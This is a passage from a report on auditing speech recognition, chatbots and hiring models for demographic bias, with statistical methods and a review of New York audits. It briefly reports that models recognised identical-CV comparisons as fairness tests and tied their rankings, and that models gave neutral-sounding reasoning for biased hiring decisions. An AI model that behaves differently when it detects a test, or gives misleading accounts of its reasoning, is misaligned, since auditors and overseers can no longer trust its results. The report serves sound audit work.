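Statistical adjustment cannot account for factors that nobody recorded. It can also hide part of the problem the auditor is looking for. If Black customers get worse transcripts because of their dialect, a regression that controls for dialect may show no racial gap, even though their transcripts are still worse. An auditor should report both the raw and the adjusted gap.

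### Current results

Ginjala and colleagues tested nine models whose developers let anyone download them. Four of the newer ones had these word error rates:

| Model | White speakers | Black speakers | US accent | Indian accent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | 9.4% | 10.2% | 7.5% | 19.0% |
| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | 2.8% | 8.5% | 5.8% | 7.8% |
| Canary-Qwen 2.5B | 4.9% | 11.7% | 5.8% | 7.2% |
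| Granite Speech 8B | 7.6% | 12.1% | 10.6% | 12.9% |

(The figures for Black and white speakers come from Fair-Speech, and those for accents from Common Voice.)

The small version of OpenAI's Whisper had error rates of 18.6% for Black speakers and 10.5% for white speakers. The large version nearly closed this gap, and the remaining difference could be due to chance. But it did slightly worse than the small version on Indian accents.

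Qwen's error rate is three times as high for Black speakers as for white speakers, but Qwen still makes fewer mistakes with Black speakers than Whisper does. A client who chose Whisper because of its smaller gap would get worse transcripts for both groups. All four models have smaller gaps in percentage points than the 16-point gap found in 2020, but the newer test used short commands, which are easier to transcribe than the interviews used in 2020, so comparing the two tests cannot show how much the software has improved.

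Accent gaps have not declined steadily. Metzger and colleagues tested 16 systems released from 2021 to 2025 on eight sets of recordings. In each set, they compared the error rate for a standard American or British accent with the rate for the accent that had the highest average error. The average gap ranged from 9 points for Irish English to 26 for Vietnamese-accented English, and it fell significantly over time in only two of the eight sets. Choosing the worst accent makes the gaps look large, and a sequence of releases from different companies does not show how well the best current product performs. Still, some new releases did much worse than older ones on minority accents, which is a good reason to repeat an audit after an update.

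*Voice of India*, which covered products from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others, found only small differences by sex, age and income.

The software tested in an audit may be older than the publication date suggests. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) reports that Apple's error rate was 24% for African American speakers in the Pacific Northwest and 14% for white speakers. Scott (2023) had already tested four commercial systems on speakers from four ethnic groups in that region, in *A Comparative Analysis of Transcription Errors from Major Commercial Automatic Speech Recognition*, so the 2025 figures may come from software that dates from 2023 or earlier.

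People with speech impairments face some of the largest gaps in accuracy. Dysarthria, for example, is a group of disorders that weaken control of the muscles used in speech. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (2025) cites earlier studies in which error rates often exceeded 30% for people with moderate dysarthria and 60% for severe cases. An auditor who recruits only people without speech impairments will miss these errors.

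### Invented text

Speech recognition software sometimes writes fluent sentences that nobody said. In a 2024 study, Koenecke and colleagues used Whisper to transcribe more than 13,000 recordings from AphasiaBank, a collection for research on aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. According to the summary in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), about 1% of the transcripts contained invented phrases or sentences, and 38% of these inventions were harmful, for example because they added violence. Whisper invented text more often for people who paused longer, as people with aphasia often do.

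An average word error rate can hide invented passages. In a test of 100 recordings with 100 spoken words each, an invented ten-word threat in one transcript adds only 0.1 percentage points to the overall rate. For recordings without speech, the rate is undefined because it is calculated by dividing by the number of words spoken. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a test in which Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of such recordings.

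Ginjala and colleagues found that Whisper large-v3 added nearly ten words for every 100 spoken with an Indian accent, compared with about one for a US accent. Many of the added words were the same ones repeated over and over, but others changed the meaning, as when advice to "grow sea monkeys" became "go and see what happens". An auditor should include recordings with long pauses and with no speech, and have someone check the added words for each group.

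### Names and interruptions

Word error rate counts every word equally, so a 200-word medical note with the wrong drug name has a rate of 0.5%, while one that only leaves out "the" twice has a rate of 1%. In *OSynth* (2026), names, numbers and technical terms made up about two-thirds of the errors in one system's meeting transcripts. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors produced by an automatic speech recognition* (2026) found that accuracy on names was hard to predict even among young British men, and warned of the risks in healthcare and policing. The auditor should list the terms that matter to the client and calculate a separate error rate for them.

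Voice assistants can also fail by answering too early, even when they transcribe the words correctly. For example, a caller might say "I want to cancel" and pause before adding "my appointment on Friday", and the assistant might reply during the pause. *Everything Counts* (2025) describes research on assistants for people with dementia, in which short mid-sentence pauses often triggered a reply.

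*Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (2026) tested voice assistants on hesitant speech. OpenAI's GPT-Realtime interrupted speakers in 13.5% of turns, while Ultravox did so in 47.9%. Waiting longer can reduce interruptions, but the assistant may then fail to answer. *Multimodal Duplex Interaction Agent* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini Live 3.1 interrupted in 19.2% of turns but answered in only 78% of scenarios. An auditor should count interruptions and missing answers separately for each group of speakers.

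### Effects on later decisions

Errors in a transcript can affect how people judge the speaker. For *Lost in Transcription* (2026), Kadoma, Shrivastava and Naaman showed 207 Americans short videos of talks by South Asian men. They used AI to give the same speakers either an Indian or an American accent, and added either accurate subtitles or error-filled ones from Google Meet. On a five-point scale, the errors lowered the speakers' average rating from 3.98 to 3.48 when they had an Indian accent and from 3.88 to 3.43 when they had an American one.

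The viewers penalised speakers of both accents about equally for bad subtitles. But if software makes more mistakes with one accent, its speakers will be penalised more often. The viewers could also hear the speakers, whereas a hiring tool that scores only the transcript of an interview has no audio with which to correct the mistakes.

An auditor can measure the effect of transcription errors by scoring every interview twice, once from the reference transcript and once from the software's. Suppose 50 of 100 white candidates and 50 of 100 Black candidates pass with the reference transcripts, but 48 white and 38 Black candidates pass with the software's. Transcription errors have then reduced the impact ratio from 1.0 to 0.79. If the same candidates pass both times, the errors have not affected who advances, even if one group has a much higher word error rate.

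## Testing chatbots and other language models

An auditor can check a transcript against what the speaker said, but a chatbot's answer often has no correct version to check it against. If someone asks for career advice or a bedtime story, many answers would be acceptable. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), a study by OpenAI of its own ChatGPT, points out that common fairness measures such as equal selection rates apply only when a system makes a decision about someone.

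Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same person can get different answers to the same question. In one test, OpenAI researchers asked ChatGPT for 5 projects in "ECE", which can stand for early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. ChatGPT gave both kinds of answer, but how often it gave each depended on the user's name. When the researchers changed "5" to "some", the difference between names disappeared. An auditor who compared only one pair of answers, or tested only one wording, could have reached a misleading conclusion.

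### Counterfactual prompts

The simplest method is a counterfactual test, like sending a hiring tool the same CV under two names. Suppose an auditor sends a customer-service chatbot 500 questions twice, once under a name typical of group A and once under a name typical of group B. Judges who cannot see the names then compare each pair of answers. They rate the answers equally good in 460 pairs, group A's answer worse in 28, and group B's answer worse in 12. The net gap is (28 − 12)/500, or 3.2 percentage points.

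McNemar's test shows whether chance could explain this gap. If the names made no difference, each of the 40 unequal pairs would be equally likely to favour either group. With b and c as the two counts, the statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c) = (28 − 12)² / 40 = 6.4.

This is above 3.84, the cutoff for significance at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large only about 1% of the time. A more cautious version of the test subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it, which gives 5.6 and is still significant.

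The same net gap is much weaker evidence if the answers vary more. With 128 worse answers for group A and 112 for group B, the gap is still 3.2 points, but the statistic is only 16²/240, or 1.1. An auditor can measure this random variation by sending the same questions twice under the same name. The auditor learns much less from asking ten questions under 50 pairs of names than from asking 500 different questions, just as repeated photographs of one person are less informative than photographs of different people.

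Names are imperfect signals because they can also suggest a person's income, education or nationality. Swapping names also cannot detect problems that arise from how people write or what they ask about. If a chatbot gives poor answers about a benefit that mostly disabled people claim, the answers will be equally poor for every name.

### Grading free text

Auditors can use people or another language model to judge which answer in a pair is worse. People can explain their reasons and may notice an insult that software would miss, but they are slow and often disagree. A language model can compare hundreds of thousands of pairs cheaply, but the auditor has to check that its judgments match people's.

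Eloundou and colleagues took the opening messages of real ChatGPT conversations and generated new answers under names associated with men and women and with four racial groups. The final collection had 1.1 million distinct messages, covering 66 common tasks such as writing a CV or debugging code. The researchers used a language model, GPT-4o, to judge whether the difference between two answers reinforced a harmful stereotype, such as advising Mary to become a nurse and John a doctor. Random variation would sometimes produce the reverse, so they subtracted reversed stereotypes from the total.

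On a random sample of English messages, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for all six OpenAI models tested. The rate was highest for open-ended tasks. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, had a rate above 2% when asked to write a story, while the others stayed below 1% on every task. The researchers found no significant differences between groups in the quality of the answers.

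They then compared GPT-4o's judgments with those of people recruited online. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of ratings rose and fell together perfectly, and 0 that they were unrelated:

| Stereotypes compared | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|
| Women and men | 0.86 |
| Asian and white | 0.75 |
| Black and white | 0.67 |
| Hispanic and white | 0.34 |

The low rate of gender stereotypes is therefore fairly credible, but a low rate for Hispanic names could mean that the grader missed stereotypes. Graders can also be too confident. When GPT-4o compared two short answers about a grammar mistake, it rated one as certain to use simpler language, while people leaned slightly towards the other.

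The researchers concluded that graders from other companies were not substantially better. But one of Meta's Llama models reached 0.69 on the Hispanic comparison, twice GPT-4o's figure, while doing slightly worse on gender. The gender check used only 50 pairs of answers, so small differences between graders mean little. An auditor should test several graders against people from the relevant groups before choosing one, and show each pair of answers in both orders in case the grader tends to pick whichever comes first.

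The study is now mainly useful as a template for outside audits. OpenAI tested its own product with private conversations that nobody else can use, and the models it tested date from 2024 or earlier.

### Dialect prejudice

People rarely tell a chatbot their race, but the way they write may suggest it. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted a linguistics method called the matched-guise test, in which people judge speakers of different dialects. They gave language models 2,019 tweets in African American English and versions of the same tweets in standard American English. They also used tweets in each dialect whose meanings did not match. The models then completed sentences about the kind of person who would say such things.

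GPT-4 linked speakers of African American English most strongly with the words "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the prompts explicitly named African Americans instead, the top words were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". A test that only mentioned race openly would have missed the negative associations with the dialect. Training with human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers, had improved what models wrote about African Americans but had no clear effect on the dialect associations.

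The researchers also asked the models to make decisions about imaginary people. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, they chose to convict in 68.7% of cases when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. For defendants who had committed murder, they chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases for African American English and 22.8% for standard English.

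These percentages are a poor guide to current products. Ten of the 12 model versions tested were of GPT-2, RoBERTa or T5, which were already old, and courts do not decide cases on a single tweet. The contrast between open and hidden stereotypes is a better guide, because it was strongest in the two newest models. The journal version, *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, appeared in August 2024.

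*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) used the same pairs of tweets to test three newer models: Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model. The models scored each tweet from 1 to 5 on traits such as intelligence, politeness and laziness. They rated the African American English versions worse on nearly every trait, and the gaps generally grew when both versions were presented together. For DeepSeek, the average gap, measured relative to the variation in the scores, was about 52% larger when the versions were presented together. Other versions of Llama did not show a consistent increase.

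The gaps were largest in traits such as articulation and sophistication, and there was almost no gap in determination. The models rated the tweets rather than the people who wrote them, so some of the gap may reflect a preference for formal writing. That preference would still matter for a product that scores cover letters, but the auditor should measure the final score as well as the traits.

Stating an identity and writing in a dialect can affect a chatbot's responses differently. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) tested two models that anyone can download, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B. The models refused more requests when users said they were Black, but not when the request was in African American English. The researchers wrote their dialect prompts with help from a language model, and one began "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this". Such prompts may not resemble how real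 users write. Fluent speakers should write them or at least check them, and should do the same for speech transcripts.

### Hiring tasks

When a language model scores, ranks or selects people, an auditor can compare the results directly, without a judge. Hiring is the most studied example. Most of these audits copy field experiments in which researchers send employers matching fictitious applications under different names.

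Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave models pairs of matching candidates for about 6,000 real US job adverts and asked whether to call each candidate. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, added details about the employer. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, asked for ratings, yes-or-no decisions and rankings. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, asked models to estimate salaries, among other things. Their results point in different directions:

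| Audit | Models | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 14 models released from 2023 to 2026 | The 2023 model favoured white and male names. Later models showed no gap or favoured Black and female names. |
| Karvonen and Marks | GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and others | With realistic details, interview rates were up to 12 percentage points higher for Black and female candidates. |
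| Vohra and Ravikiran | Five models current in 2026 | No racial gap remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons. |
| Keita and colleagues | Five models, mostly older | Estimated salaries were 1.0% to 2.8% higher for men. |

Part of the disagreement comes from the model version. Gao and colleagues gave every model the same instructions, so the wording cannot explain differences between versions. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, only the white candidate got a call in 953 of 24,024 pairs, and only the Black candidate in 443, a net gap of 2.12 percentage points. GPT-4o mini, released a year later, favoured Black names by 0.61 points, and GPT-5.4 mini showed no significant gap by race or sex. The researchers suggest that developers changed how they train models after 2023. This is plausible, but the test included only one model from that year, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Model size may also matter,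 since a small Llama model favoured Black names by 3.01 points, while a larger and slightly newer one showed no significant gap.

Context can change the result for a single model. Karvonen and Marks found little bias when they gave models a CV and simple instructions. Gaps between groups appeared when they added the company's name, location and a description of its culture, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates, even though every prompt said not to discriminate. A stricter standard may reveal an existing gap, because a tool that accepts nearly everyone has little room to treat groups differently. The models gave neutral explanations for biased decisions in their written reasoning, so an auditor who read only those explanations would have missed the bias.

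The wording of the job advert can also affect a model's choices. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that adverts with inclusive language led some models to favour candidates who were not white, while language about cultural fit had the opposite effect. The test stated candidates' race openly, so its results may not hold when names are the only sign of race. The finding is still a good reason to test a client's own adverts instead of a generic one.

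Keita and colleagues made 12 versions of each of 2,484 CVs, keeping the work history, education and skills the same but changing much more than the name. The female version might describe "Mrs. Emily Walker", an "understanding" professional and "people manager", while the male version described "Mr. Ryan Allen", a "technical" professional and "technical lead". A recruiter might reasonably expect a technical lead to earn more than a people manager, whatever the person's sex.

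To separate these effects, the researchers used the same descriptions for both sexes in 300 CVs. A male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimated salary in three of the four models when they acted as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one when they acted as a senior expert. Where this effect was detectable, it accounted for between a third and three fifths of the full gap. This result does not contradict a finding that women get more interviews, because a hiring product could favour women when selecting candidates to interview and men when setting pay.

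Vohra and Ravikiran show that the format of a test can mislead an auditor. When they asked models to rank four CVs that were identical except for the names, the models always gave all four the same rank. They also did this when the candidates differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. When asked afterwards what such comparisons were for, the models described them as fairness or bias tests 89% of the time. These ties are weak evidence of how a model would rank real applicants, whose CVs are never identical.

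The researchers therefore also used CVs of varying quality, with each racial group appearing equally often at every quality level and list position. Models described only 2% of these comparisons as fairness tests. Candidates listed first gained an average of 0.11 places, an effect at least as large as any racial difference in the rankings. An auditor who always listed the white candidate first could easily have mistaken this advantage for racial bias.

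A finding of no bias is more convincing if the test could have detected bias. Vohra and Ravikiran checked this by adding artificial disparities to some rankings. Their analysis measured a large disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not reliably detect disparities of 0.10 or less. They also nearly reported that rewording the instructions lowered Black applicants' ratings by 0.32 points on a five-point scale, before noticing that the two groups had different CVs. With the same CVs, the effect was 0.01.

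Vohra and Ravikiran's overall result does not rule out bias in one product. Gao and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-397B, one of the five models Vohra and Ravikiran tested, favoured Black names by 1.04 points. If the other four had no gap, the average across all five would be about 0.2 points, too small for Vohra and Ravikiran to distinguish from zero. A client needs the result for the model it uses, tested with the client's own instructions and adverts.

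### Cultural bias and the Singapore challenge

All these tests depend on the auditor knowing what to look for. In open-ended probing, people from the affected groups talk to the chatbot freely and report answers they consider biased. They can find problems that the auditor would not have thought to test for.

The *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, describes a large red-teaming exercise, in which testers deliberately look for a system's failures. IMDA and the non-profit Humane Intelligence first asked experts from nine Asian countries which stereotypes mattered most in their own countries. Some of the answers, such as caste in India and physical appearance in South Korea, would be missing from a typical American test.

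In November 2024, 54 experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology tested versions of Claude, Llama, Aya and SEA-LION in English and in their own languages. Another 308 people took part online in December. They did not know which model they were using, and were told to write like ordinary users instead of trying to trick it. They earned more points for getting a biased answer with fewer prompts. Trained annotators then decided which of the reported answers were biased.

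One tester asked a model for a conversation between three Singaporean prisoners convicted of gambling, drunkenness and drug use, with suitable names. The model called the gambler Kok Wei, the drinker Siva and the drug user Razif. These are recognisably Chinese, Indian and Malay names, and the tester reported that the choice repeated racial stereotypes about vice. Someone unfamiliar with Singapore might not have noticed the stereotypes.

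Annotators accepted as biased 408 of the 829 English answers that testers reported in person (49.2%) and 927 of the 1,380 in other languages (67.2%). IMDA treats this as a sign that safeguards work less well outside English, but warns that the results are only indicative. These percentages cover only answers that testers had already picked out as biased, so they do not show how often the models gave biased answers. IMDA's own staff judged the English answers, while an annotator for each country judged the others, so stricter judging by some annotators may explain part of the difference. Testers also used different prompts with each model, so the results cannot be used to rank the models fairly.

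Some prompts pushed the model towards a biased answer. A South Korean tester asked who was the prettiest, a person from Seoul, Jeolla or Gyeongsang, and insisted that the model pick one. It chose Seoul, which was also the first option. IMDA acknowledges that models may choose an option because it comes first and suggests reversing the order to check for this.

Probing is therefore most useful as a source of ideas for controlled tests. An auditor could send the prison prompt several hundred times, reordering the crimes each time, and count how often the model assigns each crime to a Chinese, Indian or Malay name. IMDA planned to build automated tests from the answers it collected. IMDA's *Singapore announces new AI Safety initiatives at the global AI Action Summit* (2025) also announced a pilot that pairs testing firms with companies using AI. In the next challenge, more than 80 participants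 from 14 countries tested AI applications for data leaks rather than bias, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026).

### Political bias

Most people agree that a chatbot should not give worse answers to women than to men, but they disagree about what a politically neutral answer looks like. Suppose a user asks whether the government should raise the minimum wage. One person may want the chatbot to give both sides equal space, another may want it to summarize what most economists think, and a third may want it to offer no opinion. The same answer can be neutral by one of these standards and biased by another. Equal space is also a poor rule for questions of fact, such as whether a vaccine works.

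An auditor can avoid some of this dispute by testing whether a chatbot treats opposing requests alike. Suppose the auditor asks for 100 pairs of speeches, one for a left-wing policy and one for the right-wing alternative. The chatbot writes both speeches in 80 pairs, only the left-wing speech in 15 and only the right-wing speech in 5. McNemar's statistic is (15 − 5)²/20, or 5, so the chatbot refuses the right-wing requests significantly more often, in the statistical sense. The company may reply that more of the right-wing requests asked for false claims.

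The auditor can have supporters of the left and the right approve the prompts in advance and rate the answers without seeing each other's scores. If both groups say an answer favours the left, their agreement is much stronger evidence of bias than a complaint from the right alone. If they disagree, the auditor should report both sets of ratings, because an average would hide the disagreement.

Political assumptions about users are easier to test because the auditor doesn't have to define a neutral answer. South Korean participants in the Singapore challenge described a common belief that young women are progressive and young men conservative, and similar beliefs about people from different regions. An auditor can ask a chatbot for news recommendations and change only the user's sex or home town. If the sources it recommends to men are more conservative, the auditor has found a stereotype.

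### Testing the deployed product

Many published audits test a model by sending it prompts directly. But a client's customers use a product built around that model, and each added part can create or remove a disparity.

The deployer usually adds a system prompt, a set of instructions that users do not see. Even a sensible instruction can affect groups differently. If a bank tells its chatbot to match the customer's style, people who write informally may get shorter answers that leave out a fee or a deadline. The auditor needs either the exact system prompt or access to the finished product.

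Many products also use retrieval, meaning they search a collection of documents and pass the results to the model. A model may write equally well in English and Spanish, but if the client has translated only half of its help pages, Spanish-speaking customers could get worse answers. Auditors would miss this problem if they tested only the model, and the client could not fix it by switching to a different model.

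Memory lets a chatbot use facts from earlier conversations. Eloundou and colleagues compared ChatGPT's answers when a user's name was stored in its memory with its answers when the name was in a profile the user had written. Harmful gender stereotypes were about twice as common when the name was in memory. Outside researchers could reproduce the profile by sending the same text to the model, but they could not reproduce the memory feature. To test it, an auditor would need a separate account on the real product for each fictitious user, so that one test does not affect the next.

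Filters block some messages before they reach the model and some answers before they reach the user. Kondapally and colleagues cite research in which content-moderation software was more likely to label African American English as rude, even when the message was harmless. Auditors should count blocked messages and refusals as results. If a filter blocks 6% of one group's questions and 2% of another's, an auditor who grades only the remaining answers will miss the difference.

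Some changes to a test's setup have little effect on its results. When Vohra and Ravikiran had models submit some of their decisions as commands to other software, as an automated hiring system might, the results were much the same as with written answers. An auditor can often find out which parts of a product affect the results by running a small set of prompts with and without each part.

The product may also change during the audit, because vendors can update a model or a filter without telling customers. The auditor can check for this by sending the same 200 prompts at the start, in the middle and at the end. If the share of refusals jumps from 3% to 12%, the product has probably changed. The auditor should also save every answer with its date and, if the vendor provides one, the model's version number. Without that record, a client who repeats the audit a year later cannot tell whether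 a smaller gap comes from a better product or a different test.

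## Calculating disparities when groups are small and data are missing

After testing, the auditor uses the counts for each group to divide one group's selection rate by another's. Judging how reliable that ratio is takes longer than calculating it, because chance has a large effect on the selection rates of small groups and many applicants never state their race or sex.

### Significance and sample size

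If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 39 of 100 women, the impact ratio is 0.78, which is below the four-fifths line. To check whether chance could explain the gap, the auditor can calculate

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)].

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups together (89/200, or 44.5%). The result is the gap measured in standard errors, and a value above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 5% level. In this case

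z = 0.11 / √(0.445 × 0.555 × 0.02) ≈ 1.57,

so the gap is not significant. A tool that treated men and women alike would produce a gap at least this large about 12% of the time. With ten times the numbers (500 of 1,000 men and 390 of 1,000 women), the ratio is still 0.78, but z is about 4.95. Chance alone would produce such a gap less than once in a million audits.

A 95% confidence interval is more useful than a yes-or-no test because it gives a range of plausible values for the true ratio. An auditor can calculate one by taking the natural logarithm of the ratio, adding and subtracting

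1.96 × √[(1 − p₁)/(n₁p₁) + (1 − p₂)/(n₂p₂)],

and converting the two results back. With 100 men and 100 women, the interval runs from about 0.57 to 1.07. With 1,000 of each, it runs from 0.71 to 0.86. The larger audit is strong evidence that the tool advances women less often, but even 2,000 applicants do not settle whether the true ratio is below 0.8.

### Why "not significant" does not mean "fair"

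A small audit can miss a real disparity. If the true selection rates are 50% and 39%, an audit of 100 men and 100 women will find a statistically significant gap only about a third of the time. The auditor would need about 320 of each to have an 80% chance of finding it. A client who wants the audit to find no disparity therefore has a reason to prefer a small sample, or to split a large one by job until no gap is significant.

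Before reporting that a tool satisfies the four-fifths rule, an auditor should check that the whole confidence interval for the ratio of selection rates is above 0.8. Selection rates of 50% and 48% give a ratio of 0.96, and the difference is not significant with either 100 or 1,000 people in each group. With 100, the interval runs from 0.72 to 1.27, so the true ratio could still be well below 0.8. With 1,000, it runs from 0.88 to 1.05, which is good evidence that the tool meets the standard.

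New York's rules do not make this distinction. Under the rules, an employer has enough historical records if the records allow a "statistically significant bias audit", but statistical significance describes a difference between groups, not an audit. In its examples, DCWP treats one agency's six months of records as too few and one employer's three years as enough, but does not give the number of applicants in either case. The sensible reading is that the auditor needs data on enough people to detect a disparity that matters.

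### Small and overlapping groups

Small sample sizes are a greater problem for intersectional groups, which combine characteristics, such as Black women or Asian men, because each combination contains fewer people. Analyzing these groups can reveal disparities that do not appear in separate figures for race and sex.

In the city's example of a CV-screening tool, the tool selected seven of the 17 Native American or Alaska Native women (41%), compared with 52% of white men. That gap is 11 percentage points, the same as in the example of 50 and 39 per 100, but z is only about 0.9. The difference would have been significant only if the tool had selected four or fewer of the 17, a ratio of 0.45 or less.

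Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, calculated the smallest group in which an audit can detect discrimination. If a tool rejects half of all applicants, it must reject at least nine members of a group of ten before the disparity is significant. If it rejects 90% of all applicants, the group must have at least 35 members, and the tool must reject every one. An employer with one vacancy and hundreds of applicants will often be in this position.

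Their method uses a standard test when the group and everyone outside it each include at least 30 selected and 30 rejected people. Otherwise, it uses a Bayesian calculation. This starts by treating all combinations of the two selection rates as equally plausible, updates their plausibility using the actual counts, and simulates many possible gaps between the two rates. The method reports a disparity if the middle 95% of those gaps excludes zero.

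Ferrara and colleagues compared this with a fixed rule that flags any gap of more than ten percentage points. They trained and tested models on 20 random splits of the same criminal-justice data. For one small group, the fixed rule found a violation in roughly half the splits, while their method consistently found none. For a large group in census data, the fixed rule missed a statistically significant gap. Their method is better at avoiding false alarms, but when it consistently finds no violation for a small group, that may only mean the group was too small for the method to detect one.

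### Multiple comparisons

If the auditor tests each group in New York's tables against the group with the highest rate, that makes 20 comparisons: one by sex, six by race and 13 for combinations of sex and race. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, a fair tool would have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95²⁰). The real tests overlap, so the exact figure will differ, but one significant result out of 20 is weak evidence of bias.

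The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each p-value must be below 0.25%, which requires a z of about 3.02 instead of 1.96. A z of 4.95 easily passes, but a real disparity in a small group may not. Auditors can reduce this risk by choosing a few main comparisons before they see the data, based on complaints or earlier audits, and presenting the rest as exploratory. They should still publish every comparison so that readers can tell whether a significant result was one of three or one of 60.

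The law adds another distortion by comparing each group with the one that has the highest selection rate, which is often a small group that did well by chance. If a tool has a true selection rate of 50% for all 14 combined groups, and each group has 30 applicants, the highest observed rate will typically be about 65%. A group with an observed rate of 50% will then have an impact ratio of about 0.77, even though the tool treats all groups alike.

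One person can change every ratio in the table. In the city's example of a tool that scores "culture fit", three of the four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men scored above the median. If the fourth had too, the group's rate would have been 100%, and all 13 other groups would have had ratios of 0.75 or less.

Small groups also make it hard to tell whether a correction has worked. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, applied several bias-reduction methods to models trained on US census survey data. Among cases where a method narrowed a gap by race or sex, 69.9% also showed a wider gap between combined groups or lower accuracy for the worst-off combined group. The rate was 55.0% when Tomar compared two runs of the ordinary model that differed only in their random seed, which also changed the sampled data. An auditor who compares results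 before and after a fix therefore needs to know how much results vary between runs without the fix.

### The exclusion of groups under 2%

*10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers* (Mufson, Moss and Lamm, 2023) notes that New York's optional exclusion of groups under 2% of the data is consistent with the federal Uniform Guidelines. The exclusion is meant to remove unreliable ratios, but a percentage is a poor test of reliability. An auditor may omit a group of 1,900 among 100,000 applicants (1.9%), although its ratio would be fairly precise. The auditor must, however, include the four men in the culture-fit example, because they are 2.4% of 168 applicants.

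Galdon Clavell and González Sendino want the city to drop the exclusion because it can leave out the people the law is supposed to protect. In the 2020 census figures they cite, women of two or more races were 1.83% of New York's population and men of two or more races were 1.57%. Together, these groups contain nearly 235,000 people. If an employer's applicants matched the city's population, the auditor would have to report on people of two or more races as one group but could omit the men and the women from the combined table.

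Simply dropping the exclusion would fill the tables with ratios based on a handful of applicants. It would be better to publish every ratio with a confidence interval, which auditors can already do because DCWP describes its requirements as a minimum. Auditors could also require a comparison group to have a minimum number of applicants, if they state that number and keep it the same from year to year.

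### What 116 New York audits reported

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough study of audits under the law. The researchers tried to collect every audit that employers, vendors and auditors had published. They did not know of any public collection kept by the city, so six researchers spent hundreds of hours searching careers pages, job adverts, privacy policies and auditors' websites. Some companies had replaced old audits with new ones, and one report disappeared before the team had saved it properly. The team put the tables into a common format, partly with software and partly by hand, and checked every entry against the original.

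The researchers found 44 reports published between July 2023 and early November 2024. These contained 116 audits, each covering one tool and one type of position. Thirty-one organisations had posted the reports, and the researchers identified 11 auditors. Holistic AI and DCI Consulting Group had each produced 20% of the reports, and BABL AI 16%. The researchers could find published audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. That does not show how many companies broke the law, because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools.

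In 53% of the audits, at least one group had an impact ratio below 0.8. These low ratios all came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex combined, and none from comparing men with women overall. When the researchers counted the tables by sex, by race and by combined group separately, 23% contained a ratio below 0.8. In 41% of those tables, a group of non-white applicants had a rate below four-fifths of the rate for white applicants. The others showed no clear pattern.

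An earlier study, which Gerchick and colleagues cite, found that 96% of 386 impact ratios in 13 reports were above 0.8. Together, the two results are close to what multiple comparisons would produce. If each ratio has a 4% chance of being below 0.8, an audit with 20 independent ratios has a 56% chance of containing at least one that is. The 53% and 96% figures therefore do not show what share of the tools discriminate, and neither takes group size into account.

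**Ratios above 1.** Under the city's definition, no ratio can be higher than 1, because the comparison group is the one with the highest rate. Yet 54% of the audits had at least one ratio above 1. Most of these were DCI's audits of HireVue tools, where the method of combining data sometimes produced a comparison group without the highest rate. Another audit appears to have chosen its comparison group only from groups that made up more than 2% of the data.

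The choice of comparison group can determine whether a group falls below the four-fifths line. If a tool selects 60% of a very small group, 50% of white applicants and 42% of Black applicants, the ratio for Black applicants is 0.70 when compared with the small group and 0.84 when compared with white applicants. Auditors can have reasons for either choice, but readers cannot compare ratios that use different comparison groups.

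**Test data.** Three-quarters of the reports used historical data, 16% used test data, and for the other 9% it was unclear which they used. Some of the test data had little or no connection with how the tool treats people. At least one audit gave fictitious applicants scores from a random number generator. If the sample is large enough, random scores will give every group a ratio close to 1, whatever the tool does. In another audit, the test data produced the same selection rate for every group.

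The researchers also found identical results, which they call "silent duplicates", in reports from different employers. Reports on HireVue tools from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington appeared to share some of the same analyses. For example, some of Pfizer's 2023 results by sex matched Burlington's results for graduates and interns. All the duplicates were in DCI's audits. The law lets employers combine their records, which may explain the duplicates, but the reports did not make this clear. Someone who counted each report as separate evidence would count the same applicants more than once.

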